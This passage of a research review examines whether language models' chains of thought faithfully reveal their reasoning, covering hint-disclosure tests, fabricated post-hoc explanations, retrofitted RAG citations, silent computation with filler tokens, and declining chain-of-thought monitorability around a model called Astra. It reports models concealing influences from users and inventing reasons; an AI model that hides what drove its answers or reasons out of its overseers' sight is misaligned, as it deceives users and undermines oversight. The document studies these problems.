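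By the single judge's count, disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of this variation. For example, QwQ and OLMo 3.1 both have 32 billion parameters, but they scored 56.3% and 81.0%. In the DeepSeek and Qwen families, the newer model disclosed more often, which Young attributes to better training, though the models differ in many other ways.

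DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% in the 2025 study. Young says the likely reasons are that the new hints were more explicit, the company serving the model may have updated it, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from its disclosure rate unless they also know the hint and the grading method.

### Asking the model afterwards

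Young also searched for hint-related keywords separately in the thinking text and in the final answer that a user would read. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of thinking texts and 28.6% of final answers. The figures were 93.0% and 0.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and 95.5% and 72.5% for R1.

Young describes this as models suppressing what they had acknowledged. The gap could also arise because a final answer is usually much shorter than the thinking before it, which makes any given keyword less likely to appear, and because it is written to justify an option. The gap still matters to anyone who reads only the final answer, because in most of these models the evidence of the hint was in the thinking, which many products hide or summarise.

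Asking a model to explain its answer may not reveal what influenced it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the scientists. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to leave that item out. Some sentences gave an extreme reason ("I hate human") and others a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. After the model answered, the researchers asked it why the item was missing.

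| Model | Item still listed, extreme reason | Reason disclosed | Item still listed, plausible reason | Reason disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The models often invented reasons instead of giving the inserted one, for example that Einstein overshadows other scientists who also deserve a mention. The disclosure rates seem to cover all 100 runs per question, including those in which the model kept the item and had no omission to explain. Counting only the lists that left the item out could raise R1's disclosure rate for plausible reasons to as much as 63%, but would barely change the results for extreme reasons.

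In this experiment, the chain of thought contained the cause in plain words, but the explanation the model gave afterwards was unreliable.

### Hints that agree with the model

Most hint tests use wrong hints and count only switched answers. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) counted every answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 puzzles about the order of objects, such as five birds on a branch, and added a hint that always named option A. Option A was correct for 146 puzzles and wrong for the other 299. The hint came in a weak version, a user's opinion, and a strong version, a "dev note" stating that the correct answer was A.

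| Hint | Mentioned when it was right | Mentioned when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| weak | 4% (6 of 146) | 29.8% (89 of 299) |
| strong | 1.4% (2 of 146) | 94.6% (283 of 299) |

These percentages aren't comparable with Young's, because R1 rarely followed the hints. It had solved 444 of the 445 puzzles without a hint. With the strong hint, it switched to the hinted answer only 31 times and mentioned the hint in 30 of those chains, so it would have scored 97% on an ordinary hint test. In one of the 30, R1 correctly identified the bird as the raven, option B, but then wrote that the developer's note contradicted this and answered A with a caveat.

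When the hint was right, R1 would almost certainly have reached the same answer without it, so there may have been nothing to disclose. Cornish and Rogers's best evidence that the hint still had an effect is how often R1 checked its work. On the 146 puzzles with answer A, R1 wrote phrases such as "double-check" or considered another arrangement 62.3% of the time without a hint and 45.2% of the time with the strong hint, a drop of about 25 puzzles. Only two chains mentioned the hint. The hint therefore probably reduced how much checking R1 wrote down, even though it didn't change the answers.

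A wrong note had the opposite effect and raised the rate of checking from 62.9% to 99.7%. A contradiction gives the model something to write about, which would explain why it mentioned wrong hints so much more often. These puzzles were too easy to show whether R1 would mention a correct hint when it couldn't find the answer alone.

### Questions with nothing planted

Arcuschin and colleagues used paired yes-or-no questions to look for a model's own tendency to say yes or no to questions of a certain type, so they didn't need to plant a hint. The chains of thought did not give this tendency as a reason for the answers.

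The rates of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04%, or two pairs, to 13.5%. When the researchers collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified as unfaithful. Ambiguous questions are a bigger problem for the lowest rates. Before several rounds of filtering, the rates ranged from 3.2% to 19.6%, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining questions are ambiguous. Such questions could account for all of the unfaithful pairs where the rate is far below 2%.

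The cause is also less certain than in a hint test, because nobody planted it. In a median of 52% of the flagged pairs, the model gave different facts for the two questions, such as two release dates for the same film, but otherwise kept the same argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that models produce facts to fit an answer, since the false fact tends to appear only where it supports the favoured answer. But their criteria select pairs with errors in that direction, which partly explains the pattern. Probes provide stronger evidence, because they could partly detect the tendency before the reasoning began.

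More thinking did not always reduce unfaithfulness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with a thinking budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. At 1,024 tokens, it gave at least one response without a clear yes or no on 27.1% of the questions, often because it lacked information. At 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and on some questions the model invented reasons for an answer.

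The illogical shortcuts in Putnam solutions involve a different kind of omission. Arcuschin and colleagues took 215 problems with answers that are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with correct answers. They had a model pick out the steps that each solution relied on and answer eight yes-or-no questions about each step, then reviewed the flagged solutions by hand. When they generated new solutions to problems that had produced a shortcut, 65% contained one again, compared with 18.8% overall, so the shortcuts are not random slips. The solutions lack a justification, but nobody knows what led the model to the answer, so researchers can't say what a faithful version would have disclosed.

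### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava make the main objection to hint tests. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any readable account has to leave most of it out. A chain that omits the professor may still correctly report the facts and comparisons the model used, which makes it incomplete but not false. A chain can also pass the test by mentioning a hint that didn't decide the answer.

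Researchers gave hints to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In every setting, when a model switched its answer, its written chain failed to disclose the hint at least 80% of the time. They then ran two other tests on these chains. The first replaced the chain with an ellipsis, which changed the answer for more than 20% of these chains in many settings, and for 60% in the highest. The second trained the model to forget a single written step and checked whether its direct answer, given without a chain, changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that the researchers could test this way contained a step that changed the direct answer when the model was trained to forget it.

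Both tests measure whether the steps affect the answer. Unlike a hint test, they don't measure whether a reader could learn from the steps that a hint influenced the answer, so a chain can pass both and still omit that influence.

The researchers also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the chain. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and chain c, both without the hint. Let xₕ be the prompt with the hint and cₕ the chain that the model writes after reading it. Averaged over questions,

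direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% without the hint or the new chain. If adding only the hint to the prompt raises this to 40%, the direct effect is 30 percentage points. If swapping in only the new chain raises it to 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, so the chains did more than justify an answer that was already settled. But a chain can push the model toward the professor's option with a one-sided argument that never mentions the professor, and the reader then can't tell that the hint made the argument one-sided.

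Their remaining argument is that a silent model may disclose the hint if it gets more attempts. They measured this with *faithful@k*, the probability that at least one of k chains discloses the hint. If n chains switch to the hinted answer and d of them disclose the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − d, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. When each chain independently has a chance p of disclosing the hint, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A chance of 10% per chain gives 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%, over 16 chains.

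With the professor hint, faithful@16 came close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B and stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. It barely rose for two less conspicuous hints, an answer in metadata tags and an option marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that models that sometimes mention the professor were probably using the hint every time and often left it out for brevity. They argue that if disclosure were random, the curves for different hints would rise similarly.

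The arithmetic doesn't support that argument. Any chance above zero makes the curve rise, and small differences in that chance produce very different curves.

| Chance that one chain discloses the hint | Chance that at least one of 16 does |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% |

The scores also depend on a judge model that did poorly when the researchers compared it with their own labels. Only 36% of the chains it flagged disclosed the hint, and it found only 31% of the chains that did. False flags become more likely with more attempts, so a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of silent chains would flag at least one in a set of 16 about 56% of the time. The nearly flat curves for the other two hints suggest that false flags were rare for those hints, but they may have been more common when chains mentioned the professor in passing. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis and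 forgetting tests on chains that contained no hint-related words, and the results held, which supports those two tests but not faithful@k. In their abstract, they also attribute much of the silence to tight token limits, although their experiment varied the number of chains and not their length.

The objection does show that not every chain that omits the hint is a false account. It is less helpful to someone who reads a single chain, because a model with a faithful@16 of 81% may still omit the hint nine times in ten. Someone who can run the model many times could search all the chains for influences that a single chain might omit.

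Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. Completeness is one of their four criteria for faithfulness, so by their definition a chain that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful even if every line is true. The dispute is therefore partly about what "unfaithful" means. Neither side disputes that a chain can help produce an answer without disclosing everything that influenced it.

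### Citations attached afterwards

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a scaffold retrieves documents for a model, and the answer often comes with citations. A citation doesn't always show where a sentence came from, though readers tend to assume it does. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the sentence, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. A model that knows the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory, then cite whichever document agrees. That citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader who checks it will find nothing wrong.

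In 2024, researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model from Cohere built to cite its sources. They took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

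Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a comparison without planted words. The comparison matters most for passages that the answer had already cited for another sentence. After planting, between 79% and 90% of answers cited such a passage somewhere, but this doesn't show that planting attracted citations, because the figure without planting was 100%. The researchers had selected passages the model already cited. For relevant passages that the model had not cited for the sentence, the rate without planting was zero. Planting four words moved the citation in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of these cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and in 2.9% on a set that used web pages.

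In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, though the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan take such moves as a sign that the model writes its answer first and then adds a citation by matching words. They acknowledge that the model may instead be following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contains words from the answer. They haven't checked by hand how often each explanation fits. Even if the model does match words, the test shows only that a passage's wording can lead the model to cite it, and the article about Ledger may still have influenced the original answer.

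They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning. The rewards depended mainly on the final answer and never on the citations. None was clearly better than the original model, and one, R-Search, was 3 percentage points worse on the web questions. On most question sets, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training.

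A more direct test would change the facts in the cited passage. If the article about Ledger named another actor and the model still answered "Heath Ledger" with the same citation, the answer couldn't have come from that article. Wallat and colleagues list a condition like this for faithful citations, but neither experiment tested it.

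## How much can a model work out without writing it down?

A chain of thought can leave out any work the model can do silently. In a hint test, the omitted work may only be a preference for a professor's answer. But models can also solve whole problems silently, as GPT-5.5 did when it multiplied four-digit numbers without writing any steps. Researchers call this *no-CoT ability* and measure it by making a model answer without written reasoning.

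### Dots in place of steps

Researchers can give a model more computation without more words by putting filler tokens, such as a row of dots, where the written steps would go. The dots carry no information about the problem, so any gain in accuracy must come from the network's computation at their positions. Lanham and colleagues found no gain in 2023. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman note in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 also did no better with filler than without it on common tests.

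"Let's Think Dot by Dot" tested whether transformers can't use filler, such as a string of dots, or had just never learned to. The paper describes training a small network, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a matching task called 3SUM. The input is a list of two-digit codes, and the network must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in both places, counting only the last digit of each sum. With the codes 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 in the first place and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10 in the second.

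A network can solve this with one dot for each pair of codes:

1. In one layer, the position of each dot adds up its pair. For 10 and 73, this gives 83.
2. In the next layer, the same position looks for a third code that completes the sum. Here 27 does.
3. The position that produces the answer checks whether any dot found a match.

Twelve codes make 66 pairs, and the network can calculate all their sums at once because no sum depends on another. With dots, the network reached 100% accuracy. Without them it failed, even though Pfau and colleagues trained it for five times as many steps, and the gap grew as the lists got longer, up to twelve codes. The theory they cite doesn't rule out that a network of this size could solve much longer lists without dots, so the network may have failed because training didn't find a solution, not because it couldn't represent one.

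The network learned to use the dots only when its training data mixed dotted examples with written chains that listed every pair's sum in a fixed order. It did not learn to use them when Pfau and colleagues tried chains closer to human reasoning, in which later steps depended on earlier results. Because most human reasoning has this structure, they thought the language models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, though they didn't rule out that larger ones might.

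Larger models did answer more questions correctly with filler. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported this in 2025 and 2026 for recent Gemini and Claude models, although nobody seems to have trained them to use filler. On questions that require combining three facts, adding a count from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Greenblatt with overturning the earlier result.

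### Four tasks for open models

Outsiders can't inspect the internal activity of Gemini or Claude, so Brauer and colleagues used two very large models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They chose four tasks in which the model has to find an intermediate value to reach the answer.

| Task | Example | Intermediate value | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
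|---|---|---|---|---|
| one fact and a number | the age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 35 | 54%, 72% | not reported |
| two facts | the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 74 and 6 | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| a letter | the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana | Chandigarh | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| equations | ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21; find 3da − 79 | 81 | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

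The models' only preparation was five worked examples in the prompt, which included filler. Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters helped less, by about 10 percentage points on Mozart-type questions, which suggests that an irregular sequence disrupts the model. When the filler became very long, it stopped helping and eventually lowered accuracy.

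Filler raised DeepSeek V3's score on two-fact sums by only 3 points, but it turned about 9% of the model's answers from wrong to right, so it must have turned roughly 6% from right to wrong. Filler also doesn't help every large model. A Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters gained 4 points on the letter task and nothing on addition.

Filler placed before the question did not help on any of these tasks, which makes sense because the network can't work on a question before it appears. Pfau and colleagues built a second task around the same fact. They disguised a list of codes with one of ten permutations and named the permutation only at the end, so their network couldn't do the matching while it read the list. With filler after the list, the network reached 94%.

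DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had no reinforcement learning for long chains of thought, so Brauer and colleagues also tested Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model. They suppressed its reasoning by starting its output with an empty thinking section. Filler raised its accuracy on the equations from 31% to 46%. When they asked the model to write the filler itself instead of reasoning in words, it complied in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25.

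These results complicate experiments that blank out a model's chain of thought by replacing it with an ellipsis or a row of dots. If a recent model still gives the same answer, it may have used the dots' positions to work the answer out again. Having the model answer immediately, with no dots, is a better comparison.

### What the network does at the dots

When DeepSeek V3 answers without filler dots, the position that produces the answer draws information directly from the question. At one layer in the middle of the network, up to 15.8% of that position's attention goes to the question. With filler dots, the question's share falls to 3% or 4%, and 13% to 18% goes to the dots, which also draw on the question.

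Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see which numbers the network had computed at each dot. On sums of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), the first fact appeared at the first few dots and the second at later ones. When the model went on to answer correctly, the sum then appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing, so in those cases the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

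To solve the equations, the model has to work out several results in a row, going from 51 to 102, then 81, then 243, then 164. Dots help with this even though they can't add serial depth. The next token is a dot whatever the network has just worked out, even when the model writes the dots itself, so that token can't carry a result into the next pass. Dots give the network more positions at which to look things up and calculate in parallel, but no series of dependent steps can be longer than the layers of one pass allow. In complexity theory terms, a network with filler tokens stays within TC⁰.

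DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers are enough for a series of five numbers, so the extra positions could help without adding depth. Brauer and colleagues compared 500 examples in each of three conditions. When the model answered at once, the values appeared in order from lower layers to higher ones, all at the answer position. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a visual comparison on a single task, but it is what we would expect if dots provide width and words provide depth. It also fits He and colleagues' finding that small networks did no better than chance on long series of rearrangements when filler replaced their written steps.

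### Transplants between questions

A number can be visible at a dot without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues tested for an effect using pairs of questions that differed only in the fact involved. For example, both questions in a pair might ask for a person's age at death plus 93, but about different people. They ran the model on both questions, then replaced its stored internal vectors for the dots in one with those from the other, leaving the question itself unchanged.

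The transplant raised the other question's answer from 96th to 11th among the tokens the model might produce. The model gave that answer 13% of the time, and 22% of the time when it had been right about the other question and wrong about this one. On the equations, the transplant raised the other answer from 236th to 15th. It changed the model's answer in 34.7% of cases, but the model switched to the other answer in only 6.4% of all cases.

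Complete swaps may be rare because the original question stays in the context, where the model can still use it. An edit to one written step can fail for the same reason. The shift in rank is more specific because it favours one particular answer. Brauer and colleagues also traced it to particular dots. In two-fact sums with 50 dots, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first fact was most often visible produced 93% of the shift from the full transplant, while the remaining positions produced little.

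### Recovering the hidden values

A researcher normally has to know which number to look for when using the logit lens, but someone auditing a model wouldn't know, so Brauer and colleagues built a method that needs no labels. It collects the tokens the lens shows at every dot in the upper half of the network, subtracts what is typical for other questions of the same kind, adds up the rest and keeps the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model is then given this list, without the question, to guess what the first model was computing.

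| Task and model | Intermediate values among the top two tokens | Recovered by the better judge model |
|---|---|---|
| one fact, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| two facts, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| letter, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| letter, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

These give the headline range of 82% to 94%. They cover only questions that the model answered correctly, which are a minority of the two-fact sums.

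Part of the judge's success on those sums also comes from its own knowledge. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, the judge still named both correct numbers for 39.2% of DeepSeek V3's examples. If the list contains "tungsten", the judge can supply the atomic number, 74, itself. But "tungsten" was in the question, so finding the word at a dot shows only that the network had copied it there, not that it had recalled the number. The 35.2% is therefore the safer figure for DeepSeek V3's two-fact sums. The equations avoid this problem because they use made-up names and random numbers, so a judge can't work out the hidden value from its own knowledge, and that value was still readable 82% of the time.

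All four tasks have an intermediate value with a short name. Brauer and colleagues acknowledge that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find. They also acknowledge that the lens misses anything the network doesn't represent in terms of its vocabulary, and that nobody had trained these models to hide anything. Their method also needs access to the network's internal activity, so only its developer could apply it to a closed model.

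### Better pretraining

Filler is an artificial way to get more silent work out of a model. In ordinary use, improvements in the model itself matter more. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) examined what makes a model's misbehaviour harder to detect from its chain of thought. It used two indirect measures, no-CoT ability and how well a model can control what its chain contains when asked. The paper found that no-CoT ability rises as a model's *perplexity* falls, and also rises with some changes to a network's design.

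Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that it gave to the i-th token that actually came next, then over N tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

A model's perplexity is 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of ¼, and 2 if it gives every one ½. The measure applies to the *base model*, which has learned from large amounts of text but has not yet had reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own figures.

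The link probably exists because people often write down results without the working. If a text contains "47 × 86 = 4,042" and no steps, a network can predict the digits well only by remembering them or calculating them within a few forward passes. Training that lowers perplexity therefore rewards computation without written steps, whether or not the developer wants this.

On December 5, draganover (2026) collected further evidence of the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asked the other leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. The main figure is available only second-hand, from Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. The summary gives an estimate that, without visible reasoning, an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes, with a range from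 15 to 50 minutes.

If the link is causal, a developer can't easily avoid the side effect, because lower perplexity is the main aim of pretraining and improves a model in many other ways. Reinforcement learning had a different role in OpenAI's results. Together with training on text written by other models, it could increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

### Looped transformers

A network can also gain depth by reusing layers. A *looped transformer*, also called a model with *recurrent depth*, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If a network has 40 layers and runs the middle 20 three times, each token passes through 10 + 60 + 10 = 80 layers of computation, although the developer stores only 40.

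Looping a model's layers lets a lower layer use a result from a higher one without the result becoming a token, which filler tokens can't do. The model may then be able to do a short series of dependent steps in one pass instead of writing them down. But a fixed number of loops also fixes the depth, so the model still has to write out a long enough series. This limit would disappear if the model could run as many loops as a problem required.

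Some designs go further and replace written tokens with internal vectors. Commentators often call such unreadable reasoning *neuralese*, and it became the main fear in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. For outsiders who want to study looping, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) identifies Ouro as the only open model family with an adjustable number of loops.

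### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique improved Astra's performance but would make it and models like it reveal less of their thinking. The article's source, a person with knowledge of Astra's development, identified the technique as recurrent depth. The article said the effect might not be a significant problem in Astra itself.

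Hashim (2026) reports in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Greenblatt said this might be the worst development for AI safety so far, if true. But Greenblatt also took the article to mean that Astra's recurrence was limited, and worried most that OpenAI would extend it until the model no longer needed words. Others objected that a few loops are much like a few more layers.

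Pachocki replied within hours, in a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*. He put the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on the architecture. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence rather than to architectural changes or training pressure on the chain. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for Astra that the model's chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

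OpenAI stated the model's depth and said that its chains of thought had become less informative. The press identified the technique, and in December draganover still described Astra as "reportedly" looped. OpenAI says the architecture was not an important cause, but nobody outside the company could check that claim.

A factor of two may also matter more than it sounds. In the small networks of He and colleagues, doubling the number of layers almost quadrupled the number of rearrangements they could follow in one pass. Those networks were trained only on this task, so the figure doesn't carry over to Astra, but it shows that doubling the depth can more than double what a network can work out in one pass.

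The best public measurement comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested Astra on mathematics with its reasoning switched off. *astra is hard to monitor* reports the institute's estimate that Astra could handle problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The post's author had expected 5 to 9 minutes, based on the model's general ability. The institute warned that it had little time for the test and that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the result.

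If the jump is real, several causes could explain it. In his essay *An Alien Mind* (September 6, 2026), Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was diminishing. He has also named better pretraining as one reason models have become more capable without written reasoning. Barlark's summary points away from that explanation. It puts Astra about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark. It also notes that OpenAI's own trend line includes Astra, which makes the model look less exceptional. Even if those figures are right, they show only that something besides perplexity changed. Candidates include looping, contaminated test problems and changes to the training data.

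The dispute was partly about a 2025 paper in which Korbak, Pachocki and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor a chain of thought. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that they also asked developers to measure that ability and report it.

### Fewer tasks that need written steps

For the working-memory view, the argument from necessity applies only to problems a model can't solve without a chain of thought. If a model can solve only one-minute problems silently, a correct answer to a 20-minute problem is good evidence that it used what it wrote. Once it can solve 30-minute problems silently, the same answer is no longer evidence that it used its chain of thought, even if the text looks the same. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve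 hard problems without visible reasoning.

A model that could solve a problem without writing anything down may still use the steps it writes. Brauer and colleagues leave open how much unwritten computation a reasoning model does while writing its steps.

As models get better at working things out without writing them down, their chains of thought may become uninformative, but they won't necessarily. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes chains that are hard to understand from chains that lack the relevant information. A better reader might help with the first kind, but if the text adds nothing to the prompt, no reader can use it to predict what the model will do.

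Models will need written notes for work that takes a person days long after they stop needing them for mathematics problems, because the longer work involves many dependent steps and results from outside the model. A coding agent may have to record which tests failed and what it has already tried, but still choose between two repairs in one pass. As models improve, they will be able to make more of these individual decisions without leaving any trace in the text.

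## Do further passes correct errors or add to them?

When a model reviews its own draft, it can correct a wrong answer or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether the review improves accuracy overall depends on how often each happens and on how many drafts were right to begin with.

### The arithmetic of revision

Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly. When it revises, it fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones. Its new accuracy is

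a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right at first (a = 0.8), and another pass spoils 10% of its right answers (b = 0.1) and fixes 30% of its wrong ones (f = 0.3). Out of 100 questions, it spoils 8 of the 80 right answers and fixes 6 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 78%, even though the model fixes wrong answers at three times the rate it spoils right ones.

Revision raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), so the bar gets higher as the first drafts get better.

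| Accuracy before revision | How many times larger than b the fix rate f must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls b the harm rate and f the recovery rate. It points out that the effect matters most for reasoning models, because most of their first answers are right.

### Self-critique without outside help

In 2023, several papers reported large gains from having a model criticise and revise its own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. Revision ended once an answer was right, which sets b to zero, so accuracy could not fall.

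Huang and colleagues ran the method with and without this help. In each round, the model reviewed its answer and then answered again with the review in its prompt.

| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised twice, without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school word problems (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
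| GPT-4, school word problems | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 could have made most of its gain on common-sense questions without self-correction. Each question has five options, so a program that replaced wrong answers by guessing at random among the remaining options, up to twice per question, would fix half the errors and reach 87.9%.

Without the correct answers, GPT-3.5 often abandoned a right option. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options tend to be loosely related to the question, and a request to look for problems can push the model toward one of them. The wording of the request also mattered. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the word problems fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after a request to report serious problems, but only to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200, after a request to verify the answer. The same request to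 verify lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.0%, and to 41.5% after a second round. None of the three requests the researchers tried raised either model's accuracy.

Two other things had made self-correction look better than it was. The first was that, in one writing task, the request for criticism included instructions that the original prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions in the original prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%. The second was the number of responses each method used. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on the word problems, while a simple vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

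Self-critique is appealing partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, each point in a network must be a different colour from the points it is connected to. Finding a colouring can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could exploit this difference. GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate call, and tried again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. The table shows how many of 100 puzzles it solved this way, and how many it solved when an error-free program did the checking.

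| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks and names the first error | Program checks 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

In a separate test of its judgment, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 valid colourings. A loop with such a checker discards correct answers and continues to worse ones. GPT-4 also rejected some expressions it had evaluated correctly. Shown expressions that all equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%. Blocksworld was the exception, where GPT-4 rejected only about 15% of valid plans and checking its own work helped.

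Accurate, specific criticism can help a lot, but GPT-4 seldom produced it. In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, with the program as checker, GPT-4 solved 60 of the puzzles when told only that its plan was wrong, and 87 when also told where the first error was. These results don't support their conclusion that the content of criticism hardly matters, which they based on repeated fresh attempts doing about as well as attempts with feedback.

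### What training changed

Training can make self-correction worthwhile. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained a model on its own first attempts at mathematics problems and its revisions of those attempts. The share of wrong answers the model fixed rose from 9.5% to 14.5%, and the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. After training, revision raised the model's accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

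The model mainly learned not to change right answers. By the formula, for a model that starts at 60% accuracy, the fall in b would add about 8.6 points and the rise in f only 2.

The source of the mistakes the model practised on also mattered. When another method trained the model on ready-made pairs of wrong and right answers, it became nearly as good at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs but worse at revising its own work.

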